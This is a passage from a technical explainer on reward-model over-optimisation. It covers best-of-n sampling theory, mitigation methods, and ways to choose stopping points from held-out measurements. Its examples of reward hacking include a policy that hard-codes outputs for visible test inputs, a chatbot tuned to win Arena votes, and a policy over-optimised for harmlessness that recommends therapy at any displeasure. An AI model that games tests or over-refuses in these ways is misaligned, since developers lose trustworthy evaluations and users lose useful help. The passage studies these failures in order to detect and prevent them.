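Suppose also that the bad responses are worse than all the others, and that the proxy ranks the others correctly. The table gives best-of-n's win rate against a single response from the reference model, measured by gold reward.

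| n | Chance of returning a bad response | Win rate by gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 31 | 3.1% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 89.6% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |

Each extra sample adds about 1/n² to the win rate by improving the best ordinary response, and subtracts about 0.001 by risking a bad one. The two effects balance near n = 1/√0.001, or about 32. If the bad response occurred once in a million draws instead of once in a thousand, the best n would be about 1,000.

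Choosing n is best-of-n sampling's form of early stopping. The choice is easier to undo than a training run because sampling never changes the reference model, so developers can return to a smaller n at any time.

If the goal is a high average reward, the best n also depends on how bad the overrated response is. In the earlier example with three responses, average gold reward peaks at about 14 samples. If the overrated response had a gold reward of −200 instead of −2, the peak would come at two samples. The win rate would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on which response is better, not on how much better it is. Two theoretical papers disagree about best-of-n largely because one measures average reward and the other measures win rate.

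### When the size of an error counts

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the proxy's error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and gold reward over the reference model's responses. They then compare a method's average gold reward with that of some better policy. The method's shortfall depends on C, which is 1 + χ² for the better policy, and on R, the highest possible reward.

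No method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C·ε²). For best-of-n, they prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the worst-case loss from over-optimisation, and the rare bad response in the table comes close to it. If the proxy overrates that response by one point, ε² is 0.001, so the second term is 1 at n = 1,000, while the proxy overrates the selected response by 0.63 on average.

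Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shrinks in proportion to ε. With R = C = 1 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n has a shortfall of 0.01 with about 100 samples, and the best method has 0.001. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which no choice of n beats the ε^(2/3) rate. They attribute this to the fact that a larger n finds better responses but also relaxes the only limit on optimisation.

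Selecting by rank alone also has a drawback. If every response scores between 0.50 and 0.51, choosing among them gains almost nothing, yet best-of-100 still makes the top-ranked ones nearly 100 times as likely.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty without any training. It works in three steps:

1. Draw n responses, score them, and find the number λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) is 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty.
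2. Draw a second batch and consider its responses one at a time. Accept each with probability max(0, score − λ)/(R − λ).
3. Return the first response accepted, or one further draw if none is.

Suppose the first batch has scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, with R = 1 and β = 0.2. Then λ is 0.4, because the four values in step 1 are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average 1. The method never accepts a response that scores below 0.4. It accepts a response scoring 0.6 with probability 1/3 and always accepts one scoring 1. The top response becomes three times as likely as under the reference model, and drawing more samples does not raise that factor. If all scores lie between 0.50 and 0.51, a β of 0.1 changes each probability by only about 5%.

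With a well-chosen β, this method achieves the best possible rate, but it needs about 1/ε samples (1,000 in the example above), while best-of-n needs about ε^(−2/3) (100). Its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Gold reward can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. Choosing β well requires knowing C and ε, which developers normally don't know.

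Huang and colleagues also identify a case in which plain best-of-n is good enough. If the better policy makes each response at most a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does, best-of-n with a suitable n matches the best rate up to a logarithmic factor. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition. For example, if the reference model is right 10% of the time, a policy that is always right need only make each correct answer ten times as likely.

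### When only the ranking counts

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Sriraman and Block (an author of both papers), reaches a more favourable conclusion. It replaces squared error with the *pairwise error*, the probability that the proxy and gold rewards rank two responses from the reference model differently. A pair that is tied under only one of the rewards counts as half an error. In the table's example, the pairwise error is 0.2%, because the proxy is wrong whenever exactly one of the two responses is bad.

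Pairwise error suits best-of-n better than squared error in one respect, because rescaling the proxy scores changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or the response that best-of-n picks. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so their training controls pairwise error more directly.

Sriraman and Block prove that, with a pairwise error of e, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of a better policy's by at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first, n·e·ln(1/e), is the loss from over-optimisation. The second measures how much of the better policy's probability exceeds n/ln(1/e) times the reference model's probability for the same responses. No other method can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

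The earlier negative result depends on rare responses with very high rewards, so it does not carry over to win rate. A policy that always returns a response from the top 1% wins 99.5% of comparisons with the reference model, and one that always returns one from the top 0.1% wins 99.95%. Missing the very best responses therefore lowers the win rate by less than half a percentage point, but it could lose most of the achievable reward if those responses were a hundred times more valuable.

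Both results can therefore be true. But win rate counts a dangerous answer as a loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one, so the second result offers little reassurance where a rare mistake is very harmful. A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average reward either.

Best-of-n can over-optimise under both measures, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws n responses and returns one at random from the top n/M. In the table's example, with M = 20 and n = 1,000, the variant picks from the top 50, which contain one bad response on average. It therefore returns a bad response 2% of the time and wins about 95.6% of comparisons. Best-of-1,000 wins 36.8%, and best-of-n wins only 93.9% even with the best choice of n. With 10,000 samples, about ten of the variant's top 500 would be bad, so the risk would still be 2%.

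The number of samples no longer controls how strongly the method optimises, because no response can become more than about M times as likely. But developers must still choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain dominant where a decline at large n doesn't matter. They also construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism has a much lower win rate than their variant at every β.

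The available experiments don't settle which method is better in practice. Huang and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K school mathematics problems and other tasks. Plain best-of-n got worse at large n while their method did not, and in several cases their method also reached a higher peak. Sriraman and Block read the same experiments as mostly favouring best-of-n with a well-tuned n, because it scored higher or needed fewer samples.

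### The tails of right and wrong answers

These guarantees describe worst cases but don't show whether accuracy will rise or fall with n for a particular reward model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) answers this for questions with checkable answers, using the scores of correct and incorrect responses. Best-of-n selects a correct response only if the highest-scoring correct response scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one.

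Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions, each with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n draws is then roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). With few samples, the group with the higher mean usually wins. As n grows, the term with σ dominates, so the group with the wider spread wins eventually. This gives four patterns:

| | Correct scores have the wider spread | Incorrect scores have the wider spread |
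|---|---|---|
| Correct scores have the higher mean | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Incorrect scores have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

Over-optimisation is the top right case. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate number of samples at which incorrect responses catch up:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Yano and colleagues report the average score statistics of several reward models on GSM8K answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For the reward model RAMO, the means are −2.8 and −4 and the standard deviations about 0.70 and 1.18, so n* is about 22. For a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, the means are 4.2 and 1.1 and the standard deviations about 1.38 and 2.30, which gives about 280. RAMO has a smaller gap between its means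 relative to the difference in spread, and the exponential greatly magnifies this. Small errors in the estimates therefore change n* a great deal.

The theory also explains why best-of-n accuracy often rises slowly, even when it keeps rising. If a single response is correct with probability p, the chance that all n responses are wrong is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially with n. With an imperfect reward model and normally distributed scores, the chance of picking a wrong answer shrinks more slowly, roughly as a power of n.

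Scores simulated from normal distributions reproduced the four patterns, and the predicted turning point agreed well with the observed one. Yano and colleagues also tested the theory on real scores, using 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Correct responses had the higher mean score in 89% of the combinations. In 71% of all combinations, correct responses had the higher mean but incorrect responses had the wider spread, and for these the theory predicts an eventual decline.

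For most reward models, that decline did not show in overall accuracy. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. On the problems where over-optimisation occurred, accuracy peaked at 16.3% at n = 256 and then fell to 3.7%. Average accuracy can therefore keep rising while accuracy on some problems falls sharply. The figures at the largest n are less reliable, however, because most samples of 8,192 drawn from the same 10,000 responses have the same top-scoring response.

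Real scores also fit a normal distribution only loosely. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and one set of mathematics answers, the scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality in 41% of the groups of correct answers and 9% of the groups of incorrect ones. Skewed distributions fit better. The formula for n* assumes normal scores, although the general argument about tails does not.

Yano and colleagues use that formula in a stopping rule that works without knowing the correct answers. As responses arrive, the system fits a mixture of two normal distributions to their scores and treats the group with the higher mean as correct. If the other group has the wider spread, the system estimates n* and stops after that many samples, or after 32 if n* is smaller.

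With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the rule used 28% fewer samples at a budget of 8,192 and left overall accuracy unchanged at 37.3%. On the problems where over-optimisation occurred, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, still less than half the peak. The rule is better at saving computation than at finding the best n. It can also stop too early when incorrect responses have the higher mean but the narrower spread, because it then mislabels the two groups. That pattern occurred in 1.4% of cases.

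### Lowering the scores of unusual responses

Stopping early can miss good responses in later samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead proposes keeping all the samples and lowering the scores of those that look unfamiliar. The method, called *caution*, judges how unfamiliar a response is by how badly a small network predicts it. Some reinforcement learning systems use the same kind of prediction error to encourage exploration, by rewarding an agent for reaching situations where the error is high.

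Developers have the language model answer a set of training prompts. They run these answers through the reward model and record its internal representation of each at an intermediate layer. They then train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce those representations. When the system chooses among n responses, it measures the predictor's squared error on each and subtracts a multiple of that error from the proxy reward. The error should be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones.

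For example, suppose both quantities are on a common scale and each has a weight of 0.5. A response with a proxy reward of 3 and a prediction error of 4 gets a combined score of −0.5. One with a proxy reward of 2 and an error of 0.5 gets 0.75, so best-of-n selects it despite its lower proxy reward.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the open reward model OASST, and up to 512 samples. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512 on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and varied reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard.

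| Selection by | GSM8K: peak | GSM8K: n = 512 | MATH-500: peak | MATH-500: n = 512 | BigBench-Hard: peak | BigBench-Hard: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points and removed most of the decline. The paper describes accuracy as improving at every n, but its figures show a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response worked better than using the reward model at all. These results show that caution can limit the damage from a bad reward model, but this reward model was a poor guide to those tasks from the start.

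Part of the gain may come from a preference for the expected format. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required answer format, and caution moved it to 996th place. For another problem, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Familiarity is a useful sign of quality when typical answers are mostly sound, but relying on it would not correct a bias that typical answers share, and it penalises unusually good answers as well as unusually bad ones.

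Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representations better but selected worse answers, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well. When Yu and colleagues replaced those representations with the output of a random network, the peak did not rise, and accuracy at the largest n was at most 74.9%.

### Tuning the strength of selection

Developers who can obtain some gold scores can estimate the best n directly. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, does this with a one-time calibration. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores and replaces each proxy score with its quantile u. It then looks for the n at which a further increase would no longer change the average gold reward. If g(u) is the gold reward at quantile u, that condition is

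∫ g(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

The factor 1 + n·ln u is negative for quantiles below e^(−1/n) and positive above, so a slightly larger n makes responses below that quantile less likely and those above it more likely. At n = 10, the threshold is 0.905. At the peak, the gain and the loss from increasing n are equal.

Suppose the gold reward is 2u − u^20, where u is the response's percentile under the proxy reward, written as a fraction. The gold reward rises to 1.68 at the 89th percentile and then falls to 1 at the top. Under best-of-n, the average of u^k is n/(n + k), so the average gold reward is 2n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20). This peaks at 1.49 when n = 8 and falls to 1.15 by n = 100.

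Average gold reward can have more than one turning point as n changes, although Khalaf and colleagues claim it has at most one for any bounded gold reward. Suppose the gold reward equals the proxy-reward quantile for the bottom 99% of responses, 1 for the top 0.01% and 0 for those in between. Its average under best-of-n is 0.81 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. The claim does hold if gold reward rises and then falls as the quantile increases. Otherwise the algorithm may settle on a trough or a minor peak, so it is safer to plot the whole curve.

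HedgeTune can also adjust soft best-of-n, where a response's chance of selection is proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The best λ makes gold reward and quantile uncorrelated among the selected responses. Developers can therefore weaken the selection instead of reducing n.

A third option, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adds one, so that there is always at least one response. At the same average quantile, its KL divergence exceeds the optimal tilt's by at most 0.007 nats. This is a small gain over best-of-n, which is already within a percentage point of the best possible win rate. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson over-optimises when the average number of samples is too large.

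Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. Their artificial proxy agreed with the gold reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower gold scores. Even when the disagreement covered only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples.

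They then trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, deliberately making a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where gold reward rose and then fell, tuning n or λ found the peak. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, tuning couldn't make it useful, and the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

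### Adding a KL or similarity term

Another repair adds a term to the score that favours responses close to the reference model's usual output. A policy that always returned response y would have a KL divergence of −ln π_ref(y|x), so one version picks the response with the highest value of

r(x, y) + β · ln π_ref(y|x)

In the earlier example, the dull, good and overrated responses have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001. At β = 0.5, their scores under the rule are −0.18, 0.40 and −0.45. The rule therefore returns the good response whenever it is in the batch, and gold reward approaches 1 as n grows instead of declining.

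The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it lowers the scores of long responses more. If each token contributes −0.5 on average, 100 extra tokens lower the score by 2.5 points at β = 0.05. This could offset a reward model's bias towards length, but it could also eliminate good answers that need to be long.

A similarity term doesn't depend directly on probability. It gives each response a bonus based on how close its meaning is to that of the others in the batch. Suppose an odd response has a proxy reward of 3 and an average similarity of 0.2, while a more typical one has 2.5 and 0.7. If similarity has a weight of 2, the typical response has the higher total, 3.9 against 3.4. But the bonus has a fixed maximum, so an odd response with a high enough proxy reward can still be selected, and a larger batch is more likely to contain one.

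Yu and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Jinnai and colleagues, which penalises distance between responses in a space that represents their meaning. Yu and colleagues consider the method impractical for even moderate n because the computation it needs grows with the square of n. A batch of 100 responses has 4,950 pairs to compare, and a batch of 1,000 has 499,500.

Most of these repairs require choosing another setting instead of n, and only HedgeTune includes a way to choose that setting from gold scores. The table lists what each repair needs beyond the samples and proxy scores that plain best-of-n uses.

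| Method | Additional requirements | Setting to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the top n/M | None | M |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A second batch of samples and a known maximum reward | β |
| Stopping rule based on tails | Scores that form two roughly normal groups, and samples drawn in sequence | Minimum number of samples |
| Caution | Access to the reward model's internal layers and a trained predictor | Weight on prediction error |
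| HedgeTune | Gold scores for a set of responses | n or λ, set by the algorithm |
| KL term | The reference model's probability for each response | β |
| Similarity term | A measure of similarity, applied to every pair of responses | Weight on similarity |

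## Choosing when to stop from held-out measurements

A developer who watches only the proxy reward and the KL divergence can't tell when gold reward peaks, because both keep rising as the policy passes the peak. The KL divergence at the peak also depends on the reward model, its training data and the optimisation method, so a KL limit that suited one project may be badly wrong for the next. Developers therefore need a measure of quality that training doesn't optimise.

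### Human comparisons at checkpoints

The most direct way to choose a stopping point is to save copies of the policy during training, called *checkpoints*, and ask people to compare the responses each one produces. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe a simple but expensive remedy, which is to stop when fresh human ratings decline. Developers don't need to pause training while they wait for the ratings, since they can go back to an earlier checkpoint afterwards.

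Human comparisons can also show that the reward model is overstating gains before quality declines. If the reward model scores a later checkpoint one point higher than an earlier one, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the later one 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.4 points, quality is still rising, but by less than the reward model's scores imply.

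Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used crowdworkers' comparisons to give each checkpoint of a 52-billion-parameter policy an Elo rating. The policy improved significantly during training, but the ratings did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to a shift in the distribution of the data. They call comparing checkpoints with human feedback the rigorous way to study the problem, but collecting the extra feedback is slow and expensive, so they also looked for a cheaper test.

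### A second reward model

Bai and colleagues split their comparison data into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimised policies against the "train" model and used the "test" model only to score those policies, like a test set in supervised learning.

The experiment took two forms, each with policies of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy throughout training. The train and test scores agreed closely at first and then diverged, with the test score always lower. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

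The test score can keep rising after it separates from the train score. Suppose the train scores at three checkpoints are 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1, and the test scores are 1.9, 2.3 and 2.2. The second checkpoint has the highest test score, even though the gap has clearly opened by then. A developer who stopped at the first sign of a gap would lose some of the gain in test score.

Bai and colleagues plotted the scores against the square root of the KL divergence and found an approximately straight line. If a policy gains one point by 4 nats, for example, it should have gained two by about 16 nats and three by about 36. They expect this relationship because KL grows with the square of a small change to the policy, as explained earlier, while reward should grow in direct proportion to the change. Nobody has optimised the initial policy for this reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a peak,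 where small changes would make no difference.

The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel, so Bai and colleagues suggest using a small model's run to predict how much reward a larger one will reach. They also hope these predictions will help developers notice unexpected behaviour. But developers can't use the line to locate the peak of gold reward, because the train score may continue along it long after the test score has dropped below it.

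Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two reward models can also make the same mistake. In a talk cited by Lambert, John Schulman separates *estimation error*, where a reward model overfits its particular training set, from *approximation error*, where it can't represent people's preferences perfectly. Comparing models trained on different halves of the data reveals estimation errors, because these differ between the models. But the models will largely share their approximation errors and any bias in the labels, such as a preference for length, so the comparison can miss these.

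Bai and colleagues give an example of an error shared by their reward models. In response to a question about how US presidential elections work, one answer admits to not knowing, while another gives a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward models strongly preferred the second, although the people who wrote the example considered it worse. If a policy learned to produce such answers, its train and test scores could rise together.

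A second reward model needs no new labels if the existing comparisons are split between the two models, but each then gets only half the data. If peak gold reward grows with √(ln M), as the Qwen3 experiments suggested, reducing M from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the peak by only about 3%. Developers could instead add the second model's score to the reward, as in an ensemble, which might improve the proxy but would leave them without an independent check.

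A reward model's scores on held-out prompts can reveal over-optimisation only if that model is different from the one used in training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open training recipe that tracked response length and a reward model's score on held-out prompts every five steps. The released checkpoint came from iteration 29.

### AI judges and hidden tests

Using a stronger language model to compare checkpoints costs far less than using people, and the model need not have been trained on the same data as the reward model. But like the reward model, it may favour long, confident or well-formatted answers. Lambert says that training on preferences reliably improves scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two chat benchmarks with AI judges, without a proportional improvement in real use. In 2024, developers of one model with 7 billion parameters reported that it beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but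 the result did not hold up in practice. AlpacaEval and another benchmark, WildBench, later added corrections for length.

According to Lambert, Olmo 3's developers chose to release a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, code and reasoning over others that did best on chat benchmarks with AI judges.

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can keep some tests hidden from training. Suppose a policy writes programs and earns a reward for each visible test they pass. It might learn to write programs that recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. These programs would fail hidden tests with other inputs, so developers could detect the problem when the score on visible tests rises while the score on hidden ones falls. Hidden tests take effort to write but little effort to run. However, they miss any fault that neither set of tests covers, such as code that works but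 is unsafe or impossible to maintain.

A hidden test can also check an AI judge. In the school mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, for example, developers could have used a rule to compare final answers with the known solutions and stopped the run once accuracy fell.

### Warning signs that need no new labels

Some measurements detect unusual responses instead of measuring quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists such early-stopping indicators as a separate kind of defence, which halts training instead of changing the proxy.

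One way to check for over-optimisation is to compare the policy's scores with those in the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues did this separately for ordinary requests and for attempts to provoke harmful answers. Their policy's helpfulness scores were well within the range of the comparison data, but its harmlessness scores were far into the upper tail. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness while probably under-optimising helpfulness. Many earlier policies had recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. An average over both kinds of prompt could have hidden the problem.

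Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look inside the reward model instead. They extend *InfoRM* (2024), a conference paper on a reward model with an information bottleneck. This model compresses each response into a short list of numbers, and its training favours keeping information that predicts people's choices and discarding the rest. Miao and colleagues measure how far a compressed response s lies from those of the reference model with the Mahalanobis distance:

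D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the reference model's compressed responses, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose each compressed response consists of two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the average by 0.5 in only the first number has a distance of 0.5, which is unremarkable, but one that differs by 0.5 in only the second has a distance of 5, which is extreme.

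If the reference model's compressed responses follow a normal distribution, a standard formula gives the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. Miao and colleagues flag a response if this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. With two numbers per response, a 1% threshold flags any distance above 3.03. Their warning index is the share of the policy's responses flagged. It should start at about 1%, and they propose stopping training early when it rises.

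They tested the idea on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 identified responses that showed common forms of reward hacking, and these were consistently much further from the reference model's responses than normal ones were. The evidence therefore covers only known forms of hacking that GPT-4 can recognise. The pattern did not appear in standard reward models, so developers can't simply add the index to a standard reward model they already have.

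Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty in training. On Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy's response in 39.2% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and the unpenalised policy's in 16.3%, with ties in the rest. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. But a policy trained to keep this distance small will trigger fewer alarms, whether or not its responses are good, so developers who use the distance as a penalty need a different measure to decide when to stop.

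The gradient norm is another warning sign that needs no labels. Ackermann and colleagues found that it rose sharply as true reward collapsed. All these signs show that something has changed, but a policy can also become unusual by getting better, so they are better suited to deciding when to collect human comparisons than to replacing them.

### Noise and the choice of a checkpoint

Suppose people compare 400 of a checkpoint's responses with those of a fixed opponent and choose the checkpoint's about half the time. The standard error of this win rate is

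√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. Halving it would take 1,600 comparisons. If two checkpoints each have a separate set of 400, their win rates must differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Stopping at the first decline is unwise, because the measured win rate will fall 39% of the time even when the true rate rises by one point between two checkpoints. It is safer to continue for several more checkpoints and choose afterwards, or to fit a smooth curve through all the measurements. Gold reward is fairly flat near its peak, so a checkpoint slightly before or after the best one will score almost as well.

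Noise also tends to inflate the highest measured win rate. Suppose ten equally good checkpoints are each measured on 400 comparisons, with independent errors. The highest measured win rate will exceed the true one by 3.8 points on average. The table gives this overstatement for other numbers of checkpoints.

| Equally good checkpoints | Overstatement with 400 comparisons each | Overstatement with 1,600 comparisons each |
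|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 3.4 points |

A project that saves ten checkpoints from each of 20 runs chooses among 200. Checkpoints that answer the same prompts have correlated errors, which reduces the overstatement. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 3.8 points to 2.7 for ten checkpoints.

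Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score is a form of best-of-n sampling, with checkpoints in place of responses. The held-out score becomes a proxy too, and choosing the highest one favours both good checkpoints and those that exploit its errors. Selection is weak with ten checkpoints, but it strengthens as developers try more runs and settings. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, provides an extreme example. Lambert says Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025 with an experimental version that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

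Developers therefore need a final test with fresh comparisons and, ideally, new prompts and judges. Another 400 comparisons of the chosen checkpoint would give an unbiased estimate of its win rate against the same opponent. But if the developers choose a different checkpoint because the result is disappointing, the test has become part of the selection and they need a new one.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that held-out validation can mislead in reinforcement learning, because models often overfit to the training distribution. It proposes scoring checkpoints from the training logs, using the model's uncertainty to estimate which examples are difficult for it at each stage. This avoids a separate evaluation but can't correct a flawed proxy reward if the logs contain only that proxy's scores.

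Companies that run many training jobs may want to automate the decision to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler that uses scores on downstream evaluations to detect and stop over-optimised runs. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimised, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended far too many healthy ones, and watching for a plateau in the training loss caught only half as many over-optimised ones. The 98% figure depends on how common over-optimisation is. If one run in twenty were over-optimised and the scheduler still stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, at most 78% of the stopped runs would be over-optimised. Nobody has yet tested the scheduler on real training records.

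### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a simple rule can stop optimisation before true reward falls. The rule needs no measurements during training, but developers must know in advance how wrong the proxy could be.

The proof treats a policy as a point in space, with one coordinate for each combination of situation and action. Each coordinate is a measure of how often the policy takes that action in that situation, giving less weight to later steps. Each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest, and the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures the proxy's error. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then turns and follows that face. If θ is below 90°, true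 reward rises until the first turn, but it may fall after that.

Suppose training now moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy reward rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the angle between the movement and the true reward's direction is φ + θ, and true reward falls if this sum exceeds 90°. That is the same as saying that cos φ is below sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

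proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the proxy's maximum rate of gain

(The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem is correct.)

For example, suppose the proxy's direction is at most 30° from the true reward's, so sin θ is 0.5. After one turn, the angle φ between the training direction and the proxy's direction is 40°, and the proxy reward rises at 77% of its maximum rate. The true reward's direction is at most 70° from the training direction, so true reward must still be rising, and training continues. After another turn, φ is 65° and the rate falls to 42%, below the 50% threshold set by sin θ. The worst-case angle is now 95°, so the rule stops training. But if the true reward's direction were 30° from the proxy's on the side nearer the training direction, it would be 35° from the training direction, and continuing would have raised true reward at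 82% of its maximum rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small artificial problems, such as moving around a grid of up to 14 by 14 squares, and varied the proxy, the environment and the strength of optimisation. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule. The rule prevented all of these declines, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was more accurate. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. They also suggest learning more about the true reward at the stopping point before continuing.

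The guarantee depends on the bound on θ. If the true angle is larger than developers assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating θ directly requires some true rewards, such as expert ratings, so held-out labels are still necessary.

Applying the rule to a language model would be much harder, because the policy would need a coordinate for every possible next token after every possible text. Using d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the distance might not help, because in language-model experiments the proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d. Its rate of gain may therefore barely fall before gold reward peaks.

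### Stopping at a reward threshold

A single stopping point works poorly when training combines several rewards, because each reward may stop tracking true quality at a different time. Bai and colleagues' policy, for example, was over-optimised for harmlessness before it was optimised enough for helpfulness. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore limit each reward separately at its *proxy point*, the score beyond which increasing that reward lowers true quality.

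They looked for these points by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched a reference reply in words, synonyms and phrasing, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety. When they maximised either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this average rose and then fell.

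The two limits also depended on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the quality measurements as a function of both rewards, and it peaked at a different pair of scores from the two limits they had found separately. This peak was a prediction, since no training run had reached it exactly.

To enforce the limits, they let the weight on each reward change during training:

new weight = old weight + step size × (threshold − current score)

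Suppose the threshold for a reward is 0.20. If the score is 0.17, the reward's weight rises, so training optimises that reward more strongly. If the score is 0.22, the weight falls. In one version the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down towards the threshold. The policy's main objective in that version is to keep its KL divergence from the reference model small, so training favours the policy closest to the reference model among those that reach every threshold. Developers therefore don't need to stop training at exactly the right moment.

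Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improved scores on their quality measure. Finding the thresholds takes several training runs and many quality measurements, so they also developed a method that searches for them in a single run. Both methods still need access to the gold reward.

A threshold found in one kind of run may not suit another. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at each KL divergence but not the gold reward, so a penalised run would reach a threshold taken from unpenalised runs before its gold reward peaked. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the threshold method to a single learned reward model, using the most conservative of the thresholds found in several runs. This choice gives up some gain to lower the risk of overshooting.

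### The GPT-4o update

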